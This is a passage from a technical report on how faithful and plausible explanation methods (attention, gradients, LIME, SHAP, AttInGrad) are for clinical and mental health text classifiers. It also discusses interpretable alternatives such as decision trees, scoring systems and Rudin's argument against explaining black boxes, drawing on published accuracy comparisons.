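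If the developer deletes the first model's words one by one, most important first, the total drop in output is 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Comprehensiveness is the average of these drops, 0.75. For the second model, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model depends mostly on one word.

The highest possible comprehensiveness score also depends on how a model combines words. If either of two words is enough to produce an effect, deleting one of them does nothing, and even the best explanation scores poorly. In another pair of four-word models, the highest possible comprehensiveness was 0.60 when either word in each pair was enough and 0.925 when the model needed both. Clinical notes often repeat information, so a model that reads them may often need only one of two words. Its explanations would then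 score lower than equally faithful explanations of a model for short messages.

The limits vary as much in real models. On short business reviews, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first model and mediocre for the second. The remedy in *Normalized AOPC* is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the words could achieve, and to report where the explanation falls between them:

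normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

With this correction, the perfect explanations of both simple models score 1 for comprehensiveness. In experiments with twelve language models, the correction often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the order of the methods within one model. On news articles, for example, the rank correlation between corrected and uncorrected comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Raw scores are therefore usually good enough for choosing a method for a given classifier, but not for claiming that a new classifier is easier to explain than an old one. Edin and colleagues found this comparison between classifiers in eleven published studies.

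The correction took about ten minutes per 512-token text on a powerful graphics processor, and the time grows at least as fast as the square of the text's length. A 1,500-token discharge summary would therefore take well over an hour.

Some differences remained after the correction. The best method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on one film-review classifier and 0.44 on another when both classified the same business reviews. A developer therefore cannot assume that a method that did well on someone else's model will do well on her own.

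### Overlap with evidence spans, and clinicians' ratings

To measure plausibility, researchers often count how many highlighted words fall inside the evidence spans that experts have marked. Suppose an expert marks "hopeless", "can't" and "sleep" in the invented message, and a heatmap highlights "me", "again", "hopeless" and "sleep". Two of the four highlighted words are correct, so precision is 0.50. The heatmap has found two of the expert's three words, so recall is 0.67. The F1 score combines them:

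F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) = 0.57

Most methods give every token a score, and a token counts as highlighted if its score is above a cut-off. Researchers usually choose the cut-off that gives the best F1 on a separate set of documents. They can also try every cut-off and summarise the results as the area under the precision-recall curve.

A perfect score is not a realistic target, because experts disagree. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority or with existing annotations, the average F1 ranged from 0.62 for questions about encyclopedia articles to 0.87 for fact-checking. Annotators may also leave evidence unmarked. In the medical coding data described below, they sometimes marked only the first mention of a condition such as hypertension, so a heatmap that highlights the second mention scores lower even though that mention is also reasonable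 evidence.

Overlap with human highlights cannot show which words the model used. If a classifier relies on "me again", a faithful heatmap will score badly, and a method that ignored the model and highlighted sad words would score higher. DeYoung and colleagues' results suggest that this is a practical concern. They applied several methods to the same model on each of seven datasets. Attention agreed best with human highlights on five datasets, but gradients and LIME had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven. On film reviews, attention scored 0.417 for agreement and 0.129 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.280 and 0.187. The datasets included articles about clinical trials but no patient records.

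Clinicians can also rate the explanations instead of marking spans in advance. Mullenbach and colleagues asked a physician to evaluate the passages that their label-wise attention model selected for medical codes, and concluded that attention had identified meaningful explanations. This was a useful early check that the highlights were not nonsense, but it involved only one physician. That physician could judge whether a passage supported a code, but not whether the model had relied on the passage.

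Later evaluations of medical coding also favoured attention on plausibility. *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022) compared snippets chosen by attention with snippets chosen using the weights of a simpler model trained to imitate the main one. In the human evaluation, attention was the more viable way to support a code. In a companion paper, *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, Kim and Deng (2022) nevertheless concluded that explanation methods were not yet good enough for the system to work without professional coders, even though it predicted codes more accurately than human coders did.

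### Attention and gradients on 61 discharge summaries

Edin and colleagues ran the most direct test on clinical notes in their medical coding study, which introduced AttInGrad, a method that multiplies attention by a gradient-based score. According to their review, earlier work on explaining medical codes had never measured faithfulness or compared attention with other established methods.

Their model reads a discharge summary from MIMIC-III with a transformer encoder trained on medical papers and clinical notes, and has a separate set of attention weights for each code. They trained it ten times from different random starts. The test set had 61 summaries, each with about 14 codes, and experts had marked evidence spans for the codes. The table gives the average ± standard deviation across the ten runs for the model with ordinary training.

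| Method | Overlap F1 (%) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Gradient times input | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1 ± 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Random scores | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The two faithfulness measures differ from those of DeYoung and colleagues. Edin and colleagues divide each drop by the original output, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.30 counts as 0.67 instead of 0.60. They average over the top 100 tokens, since including every token in a long summary would make all methods look alike. They also count any rise in the output as zero, so their scores cannot show how often a method highlights words that count against a code, the polarity problem described earlier.

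Attention scored better than both gradient methods on overlap and comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. Masking its top tokens removed most of the model's output, so those tokens mattered to the prediction. But when the model received only the top tokens, its output fell by an average of 29% with attention's selection and 17% with that of gradient times input, which means attention's selection omitted more of the information the prediction depended on.

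Attention's good comprehensiveness but poor sufficiency may be due to where the encoder stores information. Attention often gave its highest weights to punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits. Such a token can hold a summary of the words around it, so masking it may lower the model's output. If everything around it is masked instead, there is nothing left to summarise. The study did not test this explanation directly.

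The punctuation also helps explain why attention was unstable. Edin and colleagues report that attention and AttInGrad varied about three times as much between training runs as the gradient methods did. Across the ten runs, attention had lower overlap and comprehensiveness when it ranked punctuation among its top five tokens more often (correlations of about −0.89 and −0.86). Training rewards correct codes regardless of where the encoder stores the information, so one run may store it at a full stop and another at the name of the disease. Attention's overlap is on average five points higher than that of gradients, but its standard deviation is about as large, so it could easily score lower than gradients in a single run.

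Setting the scores of these tokens to zero raised attention's overlap from 36.5% to 40.2%, most of the way to AttInGrad's overlap. Edin and colleagues measured only the effect on overlap. The change would make a heatmap look better, but if the model does use information stored at those tokens, it would also hide part of what the model used. A team that chose explanations by overlap alone could miss this problem.

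AttInGrad's most practical advantage for someone reviewing codes may be that it nearly always highlights at least one token. With AttInGrad, no token passed the cut-off for 3% of the annotated codes, compared with 21% for attention.

### LIME and SHAP on the same notes

LIME and Kernel SHAP took around 45 minutes per summary on a powerful graphics processor, so Edin and colleagues ran them, along with leave-one-out, on only one of the ten trained models. On that model, the overlap F1 was 39.9% for AttInGrad, 38.3% for attention, 36.1% for LIME, 32.9% for leave-one-out and 21.5% for Kernel SHAP.

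Kernel SHAP had the lowest F1 of the nine methods, but this is weak evidence against it, because it also had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, 38.9% against 35.7% for AttInGrad. Its low F1 may therefore reflect a badly placed cut-off more than a bad ranking of the words. The study does not report comprehensiveness or sufficiency for LIME, SHAP or leave-one-out, so we cannot tell from it whether these methods are more faithful than attention on clinical notes. These methods are also slow. A system that posts flagged messages every ten minutes, as Cerebral's did, could not wait 45 minutes for each explanation, although short messages would take much less time than discharge summaries.

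### When the model is wrong

Overlap was much lower for codes that the model missed. With attention, the F1 fell from 39.6% for correctly predicted codes to 27.7% for missed ones, and the share of empty explanations rose from 9% to 47%. With AttInGrad, the F1 fell from 43.9% to 35.7%. This isn't necessarily a fault in the methods, because a faithful explanation should not highlight evidence that the model overlooked.

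The study could not measure overlap for false alarms. Experts mark evidence only for codes that apply to the patient, so a wrongly predicted code has no evidence span to compare with the heatmap. This makes any overlap score less useful to a clinic, because clinicians who review flags need explanations most when the flag is wrong. A method could highlight convincing words for a false alarm without lowering its score in this test.

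### Training attention on evidence spans

Edin and colleagues also tested a model trained to pull its attention weights towards the evidence spans. Attention's overlap with these spans rose from 36.6% to 42.2%, but the overlap of gradient times input hardly changed, at 32.0% compared with 31.6%. If the model had learned to use better evidence, both methods should have improved. Edin and colleagues suggest that the training mainly corrected flaws in attention as an explanation, without changing what the model relied on.

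AttInGrad achieved nearly the same overlap, 41.9%, on a model trained without evidence spans to ignore unimportant tokens. This matters for mental health, where marked evidence is scarce. Edin and colleagues also report that their approach was more faithful, with a sufficiency of 0.18 compared with 0.42 for attention on the model trained with evidence spans. That claim is less certain because the scores come from different models, and they warn in the same paper against comparing AOPC scores across models.

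All the results come from one hospital's intensive-care patients and one model design. The team also retrained the models without any of the annotated summaries, so it could test them on 242 annotated summaries instead of 61. The overlap scores were similar, at 36.4% for attention, 32.0% for gradient times input and 41.5% for AttInGrad. Attention's score varied less between runs on the larger test set, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so some of the variation in the main experiment may come from its small test set.

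The finding that attention was more comprehensive than gradients contradicts DeYoung and colleagues, who found the reverse on every dataset. The models, texts and exact measures all differed, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Neither result establishes a general ranking. AttInGrad is a reasonable first choice for a medical coding model like this one, but a developer with a different classifier would have to repeat the test.

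### How often the methods disagree

Explanation methods that highlight the same words are not necessarily right. *Order in the Court*, by Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), examined how often methods agree. On film reviews and pairs of sentences, they compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (a method related to gradients) and two fast approximations of SHAP. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, as in the attention experiments.

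The average correlation was 0.27 among the post-hoc methods and 0.17 between those methods and attention. The average among the post-hoc methods was 0.43 for an LSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. A tau of 0.11 means two methods put about 56% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Even the two versions of SHAP, which estimate the same quantity, had an average correlation of only 0.28.

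Tau can exaggerate the disagreement that a reader would see. A follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), shows six heatmaps of a sentence that compares a film to an insurance commercial. The heatmaps look fairly similar, and nearly all highlight the word "technically", but their average correlation is 0.01. The methods pick out roughly the same words but rank both those words and the unimportant ones in different orders.

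Methods can disagree because they answer different questions, as leave-one-out and Shapley values did for "I'm not going to hurt myself", so disagreement does not prove that a method is wrong. Agreement does not prove that methods are right either. Integrated gradients and the SHAP approximation based on it agreed much more than most pairs did because they share most of their calculation, so they would also share its errors. Neely and colleagues conclude that, without a known correct explanation, a rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

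In their 2021 paper, they instead recommended tests designed to diagnose particular faults in explanations. In their 2022 paper, they suggested trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition, possibly alongside such tests, though the human check measures only plausibility.

### Five medical abstracts in October 2026

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement on medical text. The study used a transformer to sort 5,000 abstracts of medical papers into five disease categories. Without training on the task, the model scored how well each abstract matched written descriptions of the categories. It correctly classified 86% of the abstracts about tumours but only 6% of those in the vague category "general pathological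 conditions".

They then compared SHAP, LIME, leave-one-out, gradient times input and attention times gradient. For each pair of methods, they took each method's 20 highest-scoring tokens and divided the number in both lists by the number in either list. The average was 0.27, so two methods typically shared eight or nine of their 20 tokens. The highest overlap was 0.53, between SHAP and LIME on an abstract about a blood pressure drug. The lowest was 0.04, or about one shared token, between LIME and leave-one-out on an abstract about jaw inflammation.

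Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that explanations agree more when the model performs better. Average agreement was 0.33 for tumours and 0.17 for the general category, but these figures come from only five abstracts, one per category. The difference could simply be a difference between five texts, and they acknowledge that they need more. If the pattern held up, a clinic could use disagreement as a warning sign and send those cases to a person. These five abstracts can't show whether that would work, because the model classified all of them correctly. Even the abstract from the general category, where agreement was low, was one of the few that the model got right.

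The study also included no faithfulness test, so it cannot show which method to believe when two disagree. Agreement among the methods is not strong evidence either. For an abstract about children's speech after surgery, "flap" was the only word that all five methods selected. The model may have used this word to recognise a disease of the nervous system, or the methods may share a weakness. Deleting "flap" and running the model again would be a first step towards finding out which.

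### Mental health text

There appear to be few faithfulness tests on mental health text, and no comparison like Edin and colleagues' seems to exist for depression or suicide-risk classifiers. Developers do ask their models for the words that support a prediction. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) describes a public competition in which each system reads social media posts and returns a suicide-risk level on a four-point scale, the words that justify it, and any of 24 risk and protective factors present in the posts. But a system can return words that an expert would accept without having used them to choose the level.

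The results on medical codes may not transfer well to interviews. A code such as the one for endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, often has a clear basis in a few words of the summary. An interview may contain no such decisive words, and a classifier that draws on many small remarks resembles the simple model whose weight was spread over several words. Deleting any five words would barely change its output, so even a perfect explanation would have low comprehensiveness. A developer who saw that score might blame the explanation method, when in fact no short list of words could explain the result. Comparing the score with the highest possible for that model and text would help her tell the difference.

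Evidence spans are also harder to obtain, because clinicians may not agree on which remarks in an hour of conversation justify a diagnosis. Deletion tests need no annotation, only access to the model and some computing time. A team with a depression classifier could run them on its own texts before showing anyone a heatmap.

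## Decision trees and other models that explain themselves

A self-explanatory model needs no faithfulness test, because the calculation that produces its result is also the explanation. But when the model has to process ordinary language, a person may no longer be able to read that calculation, and the model may find fewer at-risk patients than an encoder would.

### Growing a tree by one split

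A decision tree sorts texts with a series of yes-or-no tests. Suppose a clinic has 100 labelled messages, 20 of them from patients at risk. To choose the first test, the learning algorithm needs a measure of how mixed the labels are. A common choice is Gini impurity, the chance that two messages picked at random have different labels (the same message may come up twice). If a share p of the messages is at risk,

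Gini impurity = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0 when all the labels agree and 0.5 when they are evenly split. For the clinic's messages it is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The algorithm then tries every available test. "Mentions a plan" sends 15 messages to one branch, 12 of them at risk, and 85 to the other, 8 of them at risk. The branches have impurities of 0.32 and 0.17, and their average, weighted by the number of messages, is

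0.15 × 0.32 + 0.85 × 0.17 = 0.19

Another test, "mentions sleep", might split the messages into groups of 40 and 60, with 10 at risk in each. The impurity would fall only from 0.320 to 0.317. The algorithm keeps the test that lowers the impurity most and repeats the search inside each branch until the groups are too small to divide.

In words, the explanation for a flagged message is: "This message mentions a plan. Of the 15 training messages that did, 12 came from patients at risk, so the estimated risk is 80%." A clinician can check the message and the arithmetic. A deletion test is unnecessary because nothing else entered the calculation.

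For the other branch the estimate is 8 out of 85, or 9%, which is above the 4.8% threshold worked out earlier from Cerebral's view of false alarms. A tree with only this split would therefore flag every message. Suppose a second test, "says hopeless", divides the 85 messages into 25 with 7 at risk and 60 with 1 at risk. The clinic can now leave the 60 unflagged. It reviews 21 false alarms and misses one patient, and anyone can see from the tree that her message mentioned neither a plan nor hopelessness.

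### Where trees stop being readable

A real collection of messages contains thousands of different words, most of which occur in only a few messages. When a decision tree tests for one word, it therefore tends to split off a handful of messages and leave the rest for the next test. The explanation for an unflagged message can become a long list of words the message does not contain.

Standard algorithms make this worse because they choose one test at a time without looking ahead. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that they may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. She recommends searching for the model that minimises

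share of training texts misclassified + λ × size of the model

where the size might be the number of end branches. With λ at 0.01, an extra branch must remove at least one error per 100 texts to earn its place. The search is hard in general, but her group's software solved one version of it in under a minute on a set of criminal records.

This formula would remove the "hopeless" test from the clinic's tree, although it is the more useful of the two. If each branch takes the label of its majority, the "plan" test cuts the errors from 20 to 11, but the "hopeless" test cuts none, because most messages in both of its branches are not at risk. If a missed crisis counts as much as 20 false alarms, flagging every message gives a weighted error of 80, while using both tests gives 41 (21 false alarms plus one missed crisis). A developer who wants a small tree for crisis messages therefore has to weight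 the errors before simplifying the tree.

Small changes in the data can also produce a different tree. Suppose the "mentions pills" test would send 14 messages, 11 of them at risk, to one branch and give an impurity of 0.21. The tree uses the "plan" test instead because its impurity is lower, at 0.19. Without two of the at-risk messages that mention a plan but not pills, "mentions pills" would have had the lower impurity, 0.18 compared with 0.19. Every later test would then have divided different groups of messages.

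Rudin accepts that this happens and sees an advantage in it, since experts can choose the model they find easiest to understand from several good ones. For a clinician, it is inconvenient in much the same way as heatmaps that change after retraining. With trees, however, she can at least see that the rule has changed, and each tree accurately shows how it reaches its results.

Rudin also points out that even a large tree can explain a single result briefly. In a balanced tree with 200 tests, a message passes through only seven or eight of them. A tree built from word tests is unlikely to be balanced, though, and an auditor would still have to understand all 200 tests.

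### Trees that imitate a neural network

Some developers keep the neural network and train a tree to reproduce its outputs. The tree is readable, but it is a post-hoc explanation, because the network still classifies the text. At best, the tree explains the cases where its output matches the network's. Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which, users cannot trust any of them.

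High agreement can also be misleading when flags are rare. If a network flags 50 of 1,000 messages, a tree that flags none agrees with it 95% of the time but explains none of the flags. Developers should therefore report agreement separately for the messages the network flags.

Two models can also agree for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and said that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, a tree could reproduce a network's flags by testing for "hopeless" while the network relied on "me again", if the same patients tended to write both. Rudin would call such a tree a summary of the predictions rather than an explanation.

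### Word weights, curves and points

Logistic regression on word counts, the method Cerebral used, can be read much like a tree. Each word adds its count times its weight to the sum s, and the list of these products fully accounts for the result. But the weights are easy to misread. If "suicidal" and "ideation" nearly always occur together, a model with weights of 1 and 1 gives almost the same predictions as one with weights of 3 and −1. A clinician who saw the −1 might conclude that "ideation" is a reassuring word, but the weight, although it accurately describes the model, has no clinical meaning on its own.

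An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

If x₁ is the number of messages a patient has sent that day, f₁ might stay flat up to three messages and then rise steeply. A clinician can look at each curve separately. This only works if one feature's effect doesn't depend on the others, and with words it often does. Using the probabilities given earlier for "I'm not going to hurt myself", "hurt myself" raises s by 3.6 on its own but by only 0.5 after "not going to". To account for this, the developer has to add a term for the pair of phrases, and each such term makes the model harder to read.

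Scoring systems are simpler still, because their weights are small whole numbers that a person can add up by hand. Medicine already has hundreds of them, including the PHQ-9. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months trying to build a scoring system by adding, removing and rounding variables. An algorithm from her group then helped him, and the work contributed to the World Health Organization's screening scale for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in adults.

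That scale uses answers to fixed questions, whereas free text must first be turned into features. Joyce and colleagues describe a model as g(f(x)), where f produces the features and g combines them. Both must be readable for the model to explain itself. Kerz and colleagues made only f readable. They measured properties of social media posts, such as sentence complexity, range of vocabulary and sentiment, and passed the measurements to an LSTM. A psychologist can understand each measurement but cannot follow how the LSTM combines them, so the team had to remove groups of features to find out which ones mattered.

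### Selecting a passage before classifying

Another design keeps the encoder but limits the text it can use. One component selects a short passage, and a second classifies the text from that passage alone. If the selector passes on only "I feel hopeless" from the invented message, the classifier cannot use the words "me again", a guarantee that no ordinary heatmap provides.

The guarantee does not cover the selector, which processes the whole message. If a developer trains the selector and classifier together, the selector might learn to send the classifier "I feel hopeless" when the message contains "me again", and "Hi" when it does not. The classifier would respond to "hopeless", but "me again" would have decided the result. Training the selector separately on evidence spans makes this less likely but requires experts to mark the spans.

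Many systems that display quotations do not base their labels on those quotations alone. Bao and colleagues trained some of their depression models to write a label and then quote sentences from the post. One target output starts with "positive" and continues with "I absolutely hate myself". Such a model has the entire post available when it produces the label. In their other version, one model classifies the post and another then picks out quotations. On a clinician's screen, the quotations would look the same as those from a model that had used only the quoted text.

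*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how much accuracy a classifier would lose by relying on a passage. In the cancer pathology reports it used, specialists had marked the words that showed which of 69 parts of the body the cancer began in. These passages averaged 14 words, about 4% of a report. A transformer trained on whole reports classified 88.5% of the test reports correctly, compared with 80.1% for one trained only on the passages. The difference probably overstates the loss, because the second model was trained on passages but tested on whole reports.

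A third model, trained on reports with the marked passage removed, scored 88.1%, almost as high as the model trained on whole reports. The rest of the text evidently contained nearly all the information needed. A passage marked by an expert can therefore be a good justification for a label even if a model trained on the whole report hardly uses it.

### Training on passages that experts have marked

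Metzner and colleagues also tested whether adding marked passages to the training data improves the classifier. They started with 87,252 reports and added either 96,679 passages, each as a separate example, or the same number of further reports. The table gives the accuracy of two versions of the model that use attention differently.

| Training data | Standard model | Model with phrase-level attention |
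|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| Reports and passages | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Reports and more reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |

The passages made little difference to accuracy, but they helped the second model with rare cancers, raising its F1, averaged over all 69 sites, from 0.597 to 0.617. More reports had a larger effect, increasing that average to 0.625.

The comparison favours the extra reports in two ways. A report has over 40 times as many words as a passage. The specialists had also marked passages in reports where they disagreed with the diagnosis suggested by automatic coding software, so the original training reports may have been unusually difficult, while the additional reports came from the general pool, like most of the test set. Metzner and colleagues still sensibly advise teams that want accuracy to label more documents, and teams that also want passages to have experts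 mark them while assigning the labels.

Few mental health teams could obtain 96,679 marked passages. When Metzner and colleagues added only 100 to 1,000 passages for each of ten common cancer sites, overall performance generally fell. They suggest that short passages differ so much from full reports that a small number of passages acts as noise.

Adding passages brought the model's attention closer to the experts' marks. Adding reports had a similar effect on one of its two attention mechanisms and a weaker effect on the other. Closer overlap makes a heatmap more plausible but doesn't make the model more self-explanatory. As in the medical coding study described earlier, the training may not have changed what the model relied on.

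### Scoring symptoms before deciding

For depression, the most natural features are symptoms. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) describes a model with nine classifiers, one for each PHQ-9 question, that look for symptoms in individual posts. A second model then uses only their outputs to decide whether the writer is depressed. The nine classifiers stay fixed while the second model trains. Otherwise, training on depression labels could turn the sleep classifier into a detector of something else, such as mentions of therapy, while its output was still labeled "sleep".

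The second model in that study is a neural network that summarises symptoms over consecutive posts, which loosely matches the two weeks the questionnaire covers. A developer could use a decision tree instead, and the explanation might then be "low mood and thoughts of self-harm are both present". That is much closer than a list of coloured words to how a psychiatrist would justify a decision.

The tree would be readable, but the symptom classifiers would not be. If the self-harm classifier responds to "me again", the tree applies its rule correctly to a wrong input. Explaining why the patient was flagged then requires explaining why the classifier found self-harm. That takes a heatmap or some other post-hoc explanation, and there are now nine classifiers to explain instead of one.

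Moving the problem has some value, because people can check whether a symptom is present. A clinician who sees "thoughts of self-harm: present" beside "I feel hopeless and I can't sleep" can quickly tell that the message does not mention self-harm. To check the same label against an hour-long interview, she would need to know where the classifier found the symptom.

Errors also add up across symptoms. If each of nine classifiers is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all nine are right for only 39% of texts. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) makes a related point about its own system, in which a language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each text and a logistic regression makes the decision. The regression learns from the wrong answers as well as the right ones, so their reliability matters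 more than it would for an explanation added afterwards.

One advantage of yes-or-no answers is that they leave much less room than scores for unrelated information. The difference between sleep scores of 0.61 and 0.63 could carry information about something other than sleep, and the second model could learn to use it. However, yes-or-no answers also don't show how uncertain the classifier was.

A model can be organised around the PHQ-9 without giving this kind of explanation. *A Cross Attention Approach to Diagnostic Explainability Using Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Dalal, Tilwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer with nine attention blocks, one per question, and calls its attention mechanism inherently explainable. The model joins the outputs of the nine blocks and passes them to a further neural network. The explanation consists of the attention weights in each block. Dalal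 and colleagues write that these weights reveal which questions contributed most to the classification, but the weights don't establish this, for the same reasons that apply to attention weights in any model.

An example from Dalal and colleagues shows the risk. For a post about feeling low, crying and being unable to leave bed, the model lists five PHQ-9 questions as answered. One is the ninth, on thoughts of death or self-harm, though the published excerpt of the post mentions neither. They present the longer list as an advantage over an existing model, which found only one question answered.

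### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can follow rather than explain black boxes afterwards. An explanation that completely matched a black box's calculation would make the same predictions, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which ones.

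Rudin also gives practical reasons for preferring such models. People often know things that a model does not take into account. COMPAS, for instance, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. A psychiatrist using a short points score could see that it leaves out a recent bereavement and adjust her judgement. Complicated models also leave more room for data errors. COMPAS needs over 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error. A model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida.

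Rudin also explains why accurate simple models might be common. Many different models can usually fit limited data with nearly the same accuracy, and the larger this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. The argument doesn't guarantee a simple model, and it depends on the available features. There may be no short, accurate tree that uses the words of an interview, even if there is one that uses the patient's symptoms.

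Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For text classifiers, the weaker rule would be easy to follow, because a word-count regression takes little time to train.

Rudin's claim that simplicity need not reduce accuracy applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as ages and test results. Free text has no such features until someone creates them. Rudin did use some text in a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, which drew on repair tickets along with other records. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data. For clinical notes, this suggests putting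 the effort into creating features such as symptoms, though these are hard to detect reliably.

In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), Grote defends part of Rudin's position. He separates simple models, such as trees and regressions, from hybrids that build readable parts into a neural network. He doubts that a simple model can equal a neural network where the network performs extremely well, so he puts more hope in hybrids. His main example is a network that compares suspicious areas in mammograms with typical cases marked by radiologists. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) As Grote notes, it is unclear how a network without the readable parts would have done, so the example cannot show how much they reduced performance.

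Grote also questions the boundary that Rudin relies on. He asks whether an attention map that developers build into the last layers of a network is really different from one they place on top. The same doubt applies to the nine attention blocks of Dalal and colleagues. But the boundary is clear enough for a short decision tree, because no other calculation is involved.

Other critics think explanations matter less than results. Grote describes the philosopher Alex John London's argument that doctors prescribe drugs that trials have shown to work, even if they don't know how. On this view, a black box that passes a good trial is acceptable. Grote replies that a model's performance carries over to new places less well than a drug's effect does. He cites a model for diabetic eye disease that had beaten specialists during its development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand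 because the lighting was poor. A new template for clinical notes could similarly worsen a text classifier's performance. A readable model would make the cause easier to find, though it would not prevent the problem.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to critics who call it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer readable models that are less accurate, because the extra errors may kill patients. It argues that the benefits of medical AI depend on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs, so preferring a more accurate black box could be the prejudice that harms patients. The dispute matters only when the readable model is less accurate.

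### What simple models cost in accuracy

In 2019, simple models classified clinical notes almost as well as more complex ones. In the hospital-note study whose attention experiments appear above, Jain and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on word counts for each of the five tasks. The table compares its AUC with that of an LSTM.

| Task | Word-count regression | LSTM without attention | LSTM with attention |
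|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Complications after knee surgery | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Complications after hip surgery | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 25 acute conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The LSTM matched the regression only when it used attention. For hip surgery, the regression also had a higher area under the precision-recall curve (0.32 against 0.24). This measure is more informative than AUC when few patients have complications, because it reflects how many of the flagged patients have them.

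LSTMs are no longer a strong baseline, but simple models have also held up against transformers on some newer tasks. *Explainable Detection of Suicide Intent in Social Media* (Chinemerem Iloh, Arthur and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of detecting suicidal posts. Logistic regression was right 93% of the time and BERT 90%. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a readable model, but it may depend as much on the posts as on the methods. A simple model can reach 93% only if fairly obvious signals are enough to label most posts correctly. Clinicians would most want help with patients who do not give such signals.

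Two comparisons with large language models, both on descriptions of physical symptoms, favored simpler models. In *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026), linear models using word counts were right 98.75% of the time and beat a fine-tuned model with nine billion parameters. The study attributes this to short texts with distinctive vocabulary. Word counts are enough when one clause settles the diagnosis, as in an example where removing the clause about silvery scales cut the large model's probability of psoriasis from over 99.99% to 0.12%.

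In *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model reached an accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.89 for the best word-count models. The word-count models were slightly ahead on F1 averaged over the diseases, with 0.88 against 0.86. The paper also credits the language model with producing a ranked list of diagnoses that always had the right one in its top three. Logistic regression can easily produce a ranked list too, because it gives every disease a probability, although the paper says traditional models cannot.

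The largest recent comparison on psychiatric text found that a fine-tuned transformer did slightly better than word-count models. *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) used 79,048 diagnostic descriptions by Spanish clinicians, with 85 possible codes. Over all pairs of texts and codes, the best word-count models had an F1 of about 0.84 and the transformer had 0.866. Ortega and colleagues attribute the gap to phrases such as "feeling empty", which express a symptom without naming it.

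That study cannot show how much performance would be lost by using a readable model, because its best word-count models passed the counts to a neural network. As in the work by Kerz and colleagues, the network combined readable inputs in a way that people could not read. The task may also have been unusually easy for word-count models. Before training, the team replaced any abbreviated diagnostic code in a description with the official name of the diagnosis, which sometimes effectively put the answer in the text.

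Butler and colleagues try to combine a language model's grasp of meaning with a readable decision by using ten questions and a regression. The language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also writes the questions and revises them based on the texts the regression misclassified. For a task on emotions in online comments, it replaced a question about exclamation marks with one about threats and aggressive actions, which identifies anger better. None of the three test tasks was clinical. The table gives the accuracy on each.

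| Task | Word-count regression | Ten questions and regression | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 80.0% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotions in comments | 31.3% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk | 62.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |
| Average | 57.9% | 63.8% | 59.7% |

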